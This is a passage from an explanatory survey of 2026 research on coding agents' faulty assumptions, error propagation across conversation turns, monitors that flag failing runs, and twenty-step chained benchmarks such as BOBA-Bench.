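More recent evidence comes from the *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts. Companies usually hide the full text for commercial models, but it is available for open-weight models. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 runs by four open-weight models, the newest from September 2026, on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna split the reasoning into single checkable claims about the task, such as what a function returns.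 An agent also running on GPT-5.6 Luna then checked each claim against the original code, the task statement and the documentation of any libraries, without seeing whether the run had succeeded.

A run contained 191 such claims on average, and the checking agent refuted 11.2% of them. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the refuted claims, they agreed with 86.3% of the verdicts, which gives

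0.112 × 0.863 ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6% of all claims. This is a lower bound, because nobody searched for wrong claims that the checking agent had missed. Even so, it comes to about 18 wrong claims per run.

Before that adjustment, the checking agent refuted 13.5% of claims about how the existing code behaves, 14.7% of claims about what a proposed fix would achieve, and 5.5% of claims about what the task requires. SWE-bench Pro tasks include detailed requirements, so an agent can find most of them in the task statement. But it has to infer the behaviour of code it has only partly read and predict the effect of a fix that doesn't exist yet. Everyday requests are often much vaguer, so agents may make more errors about their requirements.

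Only 11.3% of the confirmed errors named the wrong thing or something that didn't exist. More than half named a real function, file or setting and misdescribed what it does. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a validation method to the settings for Redis, a data store, and claimed that the program would call the method when it loaded its configuration. The program validates only the top-level sections, so the method never runs and the program accepts invalid settings without the error message that a misspelt function name would usually produce.

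### Most wrong claims do no harm

Counting an agent's faulty claims is a poor way to predict whether its code works. Of the 212 runs that solved their task, 205 (96.7%) contained at least one faulty claim, and the two runs with the most, 128 each, both succeeded. Failed runs had more faulty claims than successful ones (25.2 against 17.9 on average), but mainly because they contained more claims overall. The newer model in each family solved more tasks than its predecessor but also made more faulty claims, 60% more for DeepSeek and 130% more for Qwen.

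Sometimes the agent corrects itself in time. Qwen3.8 assumed that Qt, a toolkit for building applications, treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, but dropped the assumption when its own check failed. In other cases, the patch doesn't depend on the false claim. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated that every entry in a list of browser workarounds used an automatically generated name. One existing entry didn't, but the entry the agent was adding did, so the mistake had no effect.

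Zhao and colleagues likewise found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. But only about 27% of the runs that went wrong succeeded, since 71% of the 610 successes would be about 433 runs, against 1,184 failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different collection of runs, where agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

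The average combines very different results from different types of work. After a first mistake, agents in Rahman and colleagues' collection still solved 72% of software-engineering tasks but only 19% of terminal tasks. The software agents were no better at noticing their mistakes, which their own reasoning missed in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to the environment, where failing tests and error messages revealed what the agents had overlooked. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two kinds of task differ in difficulty and in the models that attempted them.

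Agents also have to act on the feedback. In Zhao and colleagues' data, an error signal appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but before lock-in, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a run in which the agent responds well is more likely to succeed.

### Correcting one claim before submission

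To find the claims that did matter, Wang and colleagues took the 188 patches that failed and, for each one, wrote an edit that made it pass. They then searched the agent's reasoning for faulty claims that, if corrected, would have given the agent a chance of avoiding a defect. They found 182 of these "key" claims in 127 of the runs, roughly one for every 26 faulty claims, so a key claim would be hard to find in a list of everything the agent got wrong.

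Claims about requirements made up a third of the key claims, although agents got requirements wrong least often. In one task, forum software had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash considered whether the tag comparison should be case-sensitive, decided "Probably exact" and continued. The forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user can type "LOCKED", pass the check and get the reserved tag "locked".

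The researchers then restored each failed run to the point just before submission, added a user message that corrected one key claim, and asked the agent to revise its patch. In 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), the new patch fixed the defect linked to that claim. The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. But only 21 replays (11.5%) solved the whole task. In many cases other defects remained, and in some the tests never exercised the repaired behaviour, as with the forum tags. Correcting all the key claims in a run at once led to success in 22 of the 188 failed runs.

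Wang and colleagues take the 89.0% as confirmation that the claims caused the defects, but it seems to be weaker evidence than that. The people who wrote the corrections already knew how to fix the patch, so a correction could have worked as a hint even if the claim hadn't caused the defect. A useful control would have been a message that pointed to the defect without mentioning the claim. The test does show that an agent can usually make a local repair once somebody tells it which claim is wrong.

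For the other 61 failed patches, the researchers found no key claim. Some of these patches had defects that arose during editing. In one case, Qwen3.6 miscounted the lines in a patch it had written by hand, which cut off the end of a file. Checking the agent's assumptions wouldn't have caught that mistake.

### Rerunning the agent from each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoid the need to judge from the text where a run went wrong. They restart the agent many times from different points in a failed run and count how often it succeeds. Write h_t for everything said and done up to step t. The quantity they estimate is

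V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, remaining steps)

To measure it, they rebuild the files by re-executing the recorded commands, give the agent the same messages, and let it continue with fresh random sampling. The task's own tests decide whether each continuation succeeds. The cost of step t is then the drop

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

A step that looks foolish but doesn't change the agent's chance of success has a drop of zero. Over a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's initial chance of success.

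The main experiment covers 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. All come from tasks the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, because a task it always or never solves gives little to locate.

One task was a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 the agent read the class SubFigure, and from there it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6 it decided that a different class, GridSpec, must be responsible for the spacing, and searched for it. From there it succeeded in 0 of 32. The estimated drop is

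9/32 − 0/32 ≈ 0.28

The true chance after step 6 may not be exactly zero, since 32 failures in a row are compatible with a chance of up to about 9%. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had committed to a different hypothesis. When four language models read the same run and looked for the first mistake, three chose step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth chose step 49, a test run that passed.

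In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the agent's chances of success fell gradually instead. It succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations from step 5. At step 7 it formed the idea that a function called `cancel()` was producing invalid numbers, and it still succeeded in 20 of 32 continuations from there. Its chances then fell over about twenty steps as it pursued the idea. By step 28 the researchers could certify that its chance of success was below 15%, their threshold for a point of no return. No single step accounted for more than about a fifth of the loss. The agent didn't apply its mistaken fix until step 34, so a reviewer who waited for the edit would have been too late, whereas at step 7 the agent could still have dropped the idea easily.

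Gradual declines were more common, occurring in 30 runs, while in the other 17 a single drop made up at least half of the loss. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. The point of no return followed that drop by a median of six steps, compared with one step in Zhao and colleagues' study. The two figures measure different things, because Zhao and colleagues recorded what happened in one run, while Shen and colleagues estimated what the agent would do on average from the same point.

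The method takes a lot of computation, about 331 continuations per failed run, and is not very precise. In simulated repeats of the whole procedure, it picked out the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time. The agent also had a limit of 100 steps, which 31% of the continuations reached, so some of the measured decline comes from having fewer steps left rather than from a bad idea.

### What monitors catch in time

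A cheaper alternative is to have another model monitor the run and warn when it goes off course. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the locked-in cases and flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. Detection of false premises rose from 15% to 32% when the monitor was given the task's requirements as well as its name, since a wrong assumption is hard to recognise without those requirements.

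It is also hard to find the mistake afterwards. The best of six leading models in Rahman and colleagues' tests found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. A small model trained on human labels did better. But Shen and colleagues' reruns raise doubts about such labels, because the agent's chances of success didn't fall at about two thirds of the steps their four judges marked. The judges identified the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers, though this score is harsh because the reruns themselves often miss the exact step. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

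Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tried to predict failure from the early parts of 147,002 recorded runs. When one attempt at a task had succeeded and another had failed, their predictors, applied after 20,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), picked the successful one about half the time, which is no better than chance. By that point, 88% of the agents in the largest set of runs had already run a test. The predictors were fairly simple, and the largest was a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a stronger one might find a signal that these missed.

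*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from a monitor that gives advice during the run. With it, agents solved 76 more of 300 tasks in one harness and 47 more in another. But the monitor gives advice at every inspection, even when the agent is on track, so the gain doesn't show that the monitor can recognise a false premise. The paper also tested a monitor that reacts only to fixed warning patterns in the agent's actions. In 35 of 152 failures, the agent chose the wrong code to repair, wrote faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem without showing any of those patterns, so the monitor never intervened.

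### Testing the assumptions that matter

Monitors often miss these errors, so the user has reason to ask the agent directly what it has assumed. The evidence on timing favours asking after the agent has read the relevant code and before its first edit. The user could ask, "What must be true about the code, the environment and my requirements for this plan to work? Mark anything you haven't checked."

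The answer may be long, so the next job is to shorten it. An assumption can usually come off the list if a mistake would show up at once, as a wrong function name would. The ones to keep are those that later work depends on and that could be wrong without producing an error. Each of these needs the same treatment as a user's diagnosis, a check that could refute it. In the shop, a short list might look like this:

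| Assumption | What depends on it | Check | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider sends each notification once | The lock and its test | Search the log for repeated event numbers | Event 4417 appears twice |
| One server process receives every notification | A lock that works only within one process | List the running server processes | There are two or more |
| Two charges on one order are always a mistake | The refund module | Ask the user | The shop takes deposits |

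The agent can settle the first two itself, but only the user can settle the third. Agents seldom ask such questions unprompted. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred part of the instructions for 48 tasks. Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of those runs in three harnesses, and in 26.6% in a fourth. When the instructions left out a restriction, agents finished about as often as they did with full instructions (77.5% against 77.0%) but complied with the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. An agent can't be expected to obey a rule that nobody has told it, but the result shows that users can't tell from finished work alone that a rule was missing.

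Agents can do much better when they ask about missing details. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues gave agents incomplete requests based on real freelance software jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Some of the missing details concerned how the tests would call the software, so not asking probably does less harm in ordinary work than the 6% suggests.

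None of these studies tested the whole procedure. Its weak point is that the agent's list of assumptions may be incomplete. In the Git case, the agent could have left out its location because it had no reason to consider it an assumption. Working backwards from the result may help, since "the pages must end up inside the repository" leads to checking where the repository is. Words such as "probably" in the agent's explanation are also worth following up, as the forum tags showed.

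A long series of repairs is a good reason to go back to the list of assumptions. In Zhao and colleagues' data, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. This doesn't justify a strict limit on the number of steps, because harder problems take longer to fix.

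## Why earlier turns weigh on later answers

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often made false claims to defend a wrong answer. Yet when asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

The shop's agent may have been in the same position at turn 3, when its context contained two turns of its own text about a race condition. Given only the handler and the log, it might well have worked out that the provider resends notifications. Researchers test whether earlier text has this effect by comparing the probability of an answer y to the same input x without the conversation history c, p(y | x), and with it, p(y | x, c).

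### One instruction spread over several messages

Users often reveal what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this lowers models' performance. One of their 600 instructions is a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user starts by asking how long Jay will need and then supplies one fact per message. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered from the other facts will have said three hours instead of the correct five.

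Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including Python functions and database queries, splitting the instruction across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message scored about 95% as well as on the original. Scores fell even though the models had several tries at the coding, database and maths tasks, where a conversation succeeded as soon as any attempt was right. Some of the losses in coding were smaller than the average, with GPT-4.1 falling from 96.6 to 72.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 78.0 to 65.6.

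The models could mostly still solve the tasks, but much less dependably. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times. For each instruction, they took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as the model's *aptitude*, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles as its *unreliability*. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split instruction were about 50 points apart. Even with the randomness in its output at the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was around 30 points with split instructions, compared with 2.8 with full ones, probably because a small difference in an early reply can change everything after it.

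Models scored worse when they answered early. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first proposed a complete solution in the first fifth averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control when a model answered. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the instruction was split across the conversation than when it was given in full, which suggests that the models kept adding to their first attempt without removing the parts they had guessed.

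A smaller test better isolates the effect of the earlier turns. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user repeated all the requirements in one message and the model tried again, with the earlier exchange still in its context. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list without the conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. Repeating the requirements recovered part of the loss, but scores were still 14 to 18 points lower with the earlier exchange in context.

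### Whether the early guess is the problem

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that the models are at fault. Training rewards giving a helpful answer over asking endless questions, so a model with an incomplete request reasonably guesses what a typical user would want. The simulated users never tell it that the guess was wrong and just send the next fact, which the model can easily take as approval.

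Liu and colleagues write the chance of a response R as a sum over the things the user might intend, I:

P(R | c) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | c)

The first factor is the model's ability to do a task it has understood, and the second is its ability to work out which task the user means. They argue that splitting a request across turns damages only the second, and that more capable models still have this problem. In their tests on four kinds of task, GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7 to 48.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 94.7 to 60.8, even though they put the pieces in a natural order, which Laban and Hayashi had not. They then added a "mediator", a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which recovered 24 points for GPT-5.2 and 21 for DeepSeek.

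The recovery doesn't show whether unclear requests or the assistant's earlier answers caused the problem, because the mediator changes both. It clarifies what the user wants and passes on only the rewritten request, so the assistant no longer sees its old answers. One of the mediator's system-generated rules is to ignore the AI's responses. Missing information is also an unlikely cause of a wrong final answer, because the user has supplied every piece by the last message, and models do well when they get the same pieces together.

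Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, separated the two influences in Qwen3-8B by keeping every user message and replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length. The model's predictions moved closer to the ones it makes from the full instruction. In another test, they hid only the passages in which earlier replies had committed to an answer, which helped mainly where the model was leaning towards its own earlier wrong answer. The model's earlier replies therefore cause some of the damage. Liu and colleagues still have a good point about the size of the effect, since the 39% figure applies to users who never object.

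### Planting errors in a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no guessing. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. On every turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total.

Long runs would go wrong even if the error rate never changed. A model that is right with probability p at each step gets through t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. That chance falls to one half at

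t = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run dropped below one half within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns got worse as the run went on. Either the length of the context was to blame or the errors in it were.

To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

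Larger models overcame the length problem but not self-conditioning. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with hundreds of billions of parameters, were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, but their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors in the earlier turns.

Reasoning before each reply made a bigger difference. When Qwen3 models did this, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right more than to continue the text plausibly. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh, and its reasoning didn't refer to its old answers.

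Prompting was a poor substitute for this training. Models that lacked the training still self-conditioned when told to reason step by step. An instruction to recheck the previous total helped Gemma 3 models until the extra text filled their context. It barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns also helped, and a shorter window helped more. This removes nothing useful in this task, because only the latest total matters. Old messages in a coding session often contain requirements, so removing them takes more care.

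The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that failures resembling it make up about 20% of the total in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks). These figures are very rough. The search picked out agents that kept repeating their mistakes, and an agent may do that simply because it hasn't found a better approach.

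### Carrying an error forward

A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), narrows the claim. It tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on a ledger task. In each reply, the model had to report how many records it had seen, add two numbers and say whether a record was a repeat. Its own replies stayed in the context, including any mistakes. It made occasional errors in the sums and the repeats but none in the count over 8,000 steps. An error in one part of a reply therefore need not spread to the others, although Sinha and colleagues had planted far more errors in their histories than these contained.

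Serval then changed one of the model's replies so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later, because the model had correctly added one each time, starting from the wrong number. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count each of those later steps as correct, so the two studies describe different effects. A model can carry an old error forward, and it can also make new errors because old ones are in its context. The first effect is enough to explain the shop's session, since the agent can write correct locking code at every turn and still be wrong about why customers pay twice.

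When each later message included a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was much less reliable. In a harder version, irrelevant text before each message disrupted the count, and 15 runs received one reminder just after their first error. Five never recovered, four recovered but relapsed later, and only four recovered and stayed correct to the end. However, the task required the model to continue from its previous number, so the error persisted partly because the model was following instructions. Serval does not claim to know why else it persisted.

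Errors that arise naturally may also do less harm than planted ones. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models working from their own earlier radio replies with the same models working from the true record. Averaged over all prompts, the true record made no significant difference on a standard measure of overlap with the correct reply. The exception was one over-specified prompt, under which models relying on their own replies drifted away from the correct replies within ten turns and never recovered. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handover, which it got right once the true history was restored. Word choice improved with the true record under every prompt, but this could be only because the models copied its phrasing.

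### Wrong solutions in a coding conversation

Nam and colleagues planted wrong solutions to coding problems in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's accuracy on the next attempt fell by 36% on average after five planted mistakes presented as its own, and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user.

For each model, the researchers had picked 50 problems that it failed on its first try. The results therefore concern problems near the limit of what the model can do, and routine work may suffer less. (There is some evidence against this hope. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, a model's initial accuracy on a question hardly predicted whether a planted answer would mislead it.)

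The conversations were also artificial. The planted code was a mistake the model often makes, but the model hadn't made it in that conversation. The simulated user kept asking the same question and never remarked on getting the same wrong answer, whereas real users who repeat a question usually mean that the last answer was no good.

When Nam and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, one planted mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the test, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. Most of the new errors repeated the planted answer. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, 75% to 99% of the wrong answers matched the planted one after ten planted mistakes, across seven models, compared with the third expected from choosing among the wrong options at random. The researchers had chosen the planted options at random,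 so the models were often repeating answers they had no particular reason to favour.

A correct solution in the context can narrow a model's output too. On one problem, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 different programs in 50 attempts. With a correct solution already in the conversation as its own earlier reply, it wrote the same program 50 times. On another problem, about rearrangements of three letters, Sonnet had originally counted the letters that were out of place. Given a planted solution that listed the answer for every possible arrangement, it reproduced that program exactly. If this carries over to longer sessions, an agent with one lock-based design in its context is less likely to propose a design without a lock, even if nobody has said that the lock is right.

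Opinions shifted as well. On 56 controversial claims, the models took the side opposite to their usual one in fewer than 5% of answers. That share rose to 28% when the opposite view appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and to 18% when the user held it.

### Copying, evidence or consistency

Earlier turns may weigh on later answers for several reasons, which are hard to tell apart. One possible explanation is copying, because a language model first learns to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one. Another is that the model treats the earlier conversation as evidence, much as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad propose for claims made by users. Training may also have given models a tendency to stay consistent with what they have already said.

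Sonnet's 50 identical programs support the copying explanation. Many alternatives were as correct as the planted solution, so correctness gave the model no reason to reproduce it character for character. A tendency to be consistent with itself can't fully explain the repetition, because on two of the five problems Sonnet also wrote a single program 50 times when the solution came from the user. The self-conditioning results also fit copying fairly well, since larger models are better at predicting how a text continues, but their size didn't protect them from self-conditioning.

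The best evidence that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier answers comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). The researchers had models choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them a chance to change their answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the trials, and a placeholder hid it in the other half. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice.

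The evidence explanation doesn't fit this result well, because the model's first answer came from the same question and the same weights, so seeing it again provides no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues infer a drive for consistency, and they report that the model also became more confident in the visible answer. But they calculated confidence from the probability the model assigned to writing "a" or "b". A model that tends to copy the letter already in its context would also look more confident by that measure, so the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish consistency from copying.

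The same study shows why neither of those explanations can be complete. When the models were told that another model disagreed, they gave its advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify. So whatever makes a model keep an unchallenged answer doesn't make that answer hard to change. This fits Serval's result, where explicitly stating the correct count overrode the model's own record if each message repeated the count.

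Attributing the same error to different speakers should help to separate the explanations. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put an identical mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's reply, and let the model continue. The size of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | model's error) / P(correct | user's error)

A value of 0 means that the model recovers from its own errors as often as from another speaker's, and a value of 1 means that it never recovers from its own. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. If models copy earlier text or treat it as evidence regardless of who wrote it, both explanations would predict a smaller difference.

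Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to train ordinary chat models, which rarely show a speaker correcting itself. In several popular training sets, the typical example contains no correction word such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3% without any training. If the blind spot came from a drive for consistency, adding one word would presumably not reduce it so much.

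Two things limit how much this says about long conversations. The model's mistake sat in the reply it was still writing, whereas the user's mistake came just before a new reply, so the speaker and the position changed together. The effect was also far smaller for natural errors. Of the mistakes that models had made by themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when Tsui presented the same mistakes as someone else's. For most natural mistakes, then, changing the speaker wasn't enough. (Whether a model grades its own finished code too kindly is a separate question.)

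Nam and colleagues found that, on controversial claims, the model's supposed earlier view influenced its answers more than the user's view did. In coding, however, one suggestion from the user did more damage than five of the model's own mistakes.

Copying seems to explain the most, but something like the evidence account is needed to explain why contrary advice and reminders work. A separate drive for consistency has the weakest support, because copying or a missing habit of self-correction could produce the same results.

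### Conflicting results for thinking models

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether thinking prevents self-conditioning. If it always did, most of this problem would be solved for coding agents, which now generally run on models that reason before they act.

| Experiment | Thinking model | Effect of the earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, running total | Qwen3 | No loss at turn 100, even with every earlier answer wrong |
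| Laban and Hayashi, split instructions | o3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Scores 36% and 39% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, split instructions | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | From 94.7 to 60.8 |
| Nam and colleagues, planted wrong answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with limited thinking | Lower accuracy in spatial reasoning |
| Kumaran and colleagues, visible first answer | o1-preview | More reluctant to change the answer |

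Some of the conflict probably comes from the tasks. In the running total, the user's messages contain everything the model needs, so it can ignore its old answers and add up the numbers again. In a split conversation, the model has to combine facts from several messages and notice which of its earlier guesses a new fact has overturned. More reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will notice. Laban and Hayashi found that replies from the reasoning models o3 and R1 were 33% longer than those of the other models. They suspect that longer replies introduce more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements.

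The loss also varies with the type of work within a single study. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost about half of its score on database queries but only a fifth on code, where it fell from 98.3 to 78.4. GPT-5.2 lost more than half on the same coding tasks. This compares only two models, which may differ in much more than how they reason.

The running total suggests that thinking helps a coding agent most when the agent goes back to the source, for instance by rereading the log at turn 3. Thinking about how to improve the lock would start from the old answer. None of these experiments tested this directly, and even the newest commercial models in the studies by Liu and Nam, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are well behind the models that agents use at the end of 2026.

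### Training models to recover

If models learn to continue their mistakes, training might teach them not to. Nam and colleagues started from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correctly answering questions with known answers. They added wrong earlier answers to the training conversations, so the model received the reward only if it answered correctly despite them. Compared with the same training without these wrong answers, accuracy was 43% higher when the test conversations contained mistakes attributed to the model and 60% higher when they contained a user's mistake.

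These averages cover three small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the gains were very uneven. Qwen3-4B, the largest and the best at the start, improved by 18 to 21 percentage points on questions about social situations but didn't improve on logical reasoning. This kind of training may also reward a shortcut. If every earlier answer in the training data is wrong, a model can do better simply by avoiding the earlier answer. On a four-option question, that raises the chance of a correct blind guess from one in four to one in three. A model that had learned this shortcut would do worse in a real conversation, where most earlier answers are right.

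The gains also didn't reliably carry over to self-correction, where the model repeatedly retries a problem it got wrong by itself. Nam and colleagues explain that their training restores what the model could do without the bad context. In the notation above, it moves p(y | x, c) back towards p(y | x). This helps when the model knew the answer and the context misled it. But models tend to make their own mistakes on problems they find hard, where p(y | x) may be no better than p(y | x, c).

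Lin and colleagues aim at the clean answer directly. They use two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, sees the split conversation h, including its own premature replies, and writes a final answer. The other copy is frozen and sees the full instruction f in a single clean prompt. At each position t of the student's answer, both copies give their probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the average over the answer of

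D_KL( p_student(· | h, y_<t) ‖ p_frozen(· | f, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer so far and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The student learns to answer from the messy conversation as it would have answered from the clean prompt. No stronger teacher is involved, and the training leaves the intermediate replies alone, since the model didn't yet have all the facts when it wrote them.

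After training on about 6,000 maths conversations, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on split maths problems rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, and its accuracy on full instructions stayed at 90.2%. Across all six kinds of task, five of which were not in the training data, scores on split conversations improved by 32%. This transfer suggests that the model learned, in general, to rely less on its own early replies, and didn't just get better at maths.

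The method is limited by the clean prompt, which contains everything the user said, including any false premise. In the shop example, the single-message version of the request would still include the user's claim that a race condition is the cause, and the frozen copy would probably add the same lock.

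## Checking each change before building on it

Starting a fresh conversation removes the agent's earlier replies, but the code they produced stays in the project. Cuadron and Gupta, at Amazon, measured how much harm that code can do by itself. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives an agent twenty requests in a row on the same project and discards the conversation after each one.

### Twenty requests on one codebase

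The requests come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The researchers looked for stretches of work in which developers changed both the program and its tests, and kept those where the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each set of new tests into a written request describing the behaviour they checked for, and models from three families had to accept the wording. There are 280 chains, each made of 20 consecutive requests.

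The agent starts each request on the files left by the previous one and submits when it considers the work finished. Hidden tests then check this request and all the earlier ones. The agent never sees the results and isn't told that the requests form a chain. A *silent miss* is a request that the agent submits as done although the hidden tests for it fail. A *regression* is a change that breaks something that worked before.

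Ten models attempted every chain eight times. Three of the results are easy to confuse:

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that succeed when all the work beneath them has passed its hidden tests | About 95% |
| Requests within unattended chains after which the new tests, and any earlier ones still outstanding, all pass | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
| Chains whose final code passes every hidden test | 39% to 67%, with an average of 51% |

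The middle figure understates how well the agents handle individual requests, because an unrepaired mistake in request 3 also counts against requests 4, 5 and 6. On the first attempts, only 8.6% of requests brought a new failure. In another 18.3%, the only thing wrong was an old failure that nobody had repaired. The 95% figure slightly overstates the agents' performance, because it leaves out the points in a chain that an agent couldn't reach with every earlier request passing, even after retries.

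### Small failure rates add up

The calculation is the same as for Sinha and colleagues' running total. If every request has the same chance h of bringing the first failure into a chain, the share of chains that get through all twenty without one is

(1 − h)²⁰

For the ten models, h was between about 3% and 6%, which gives

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 and 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29

The observed shares ran from 56% for Claude Opus 5.5 down to 28% for Claude Opus 4.8. This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because h comes from the same chains it is supposed to predict. The rates within each quarter of the chain are a better check. They didn't fall for any model between the first five requests and the last five, and they rose for some, including from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 3.3% to 6.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

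The failures also cluster on particular requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, against about 5% expected by chance. Some requests are hard, and some are probably unfair. Cuadron and Gupta had a model rerun the doubtful cases, and it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to tests that required more than the request stated or contradicted it.

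Agents sometimes repair earlier damage, so more chains end with correct code (39% to 67%) than finish without any failure along the way (28% to 56%). Of 1,697 first attempts that went wrong at some point, 360 passed every test at the end. Repairs usually came within one or two requests, but only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

A more elaborate harness did not help. Four models attempted 58 of the chains and completed no more of them with OpenAI's Codex harness, or with two others, than with the minimal harness used for the main results.

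### Broken code, or just agent code?

One possible explanation is that agents write code that is hard to build on even when it works. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta compared how often agents succeeded at the next request when starting from their own code and when starting from code written by the project's developers. Both versions had passed all the hidden tests so far. Across eleven models, success was about one point lower on average with the agent's own code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

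The damage may instead come from mistakes that nobody has noticed. After a silent miss, agents failed the next request's own tests 18 points more often than after a request that had passed. Part of this gap exists because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. The researchers therefore had three of the models attempt the same requests again, starting from the developers' code at the same point in the project.

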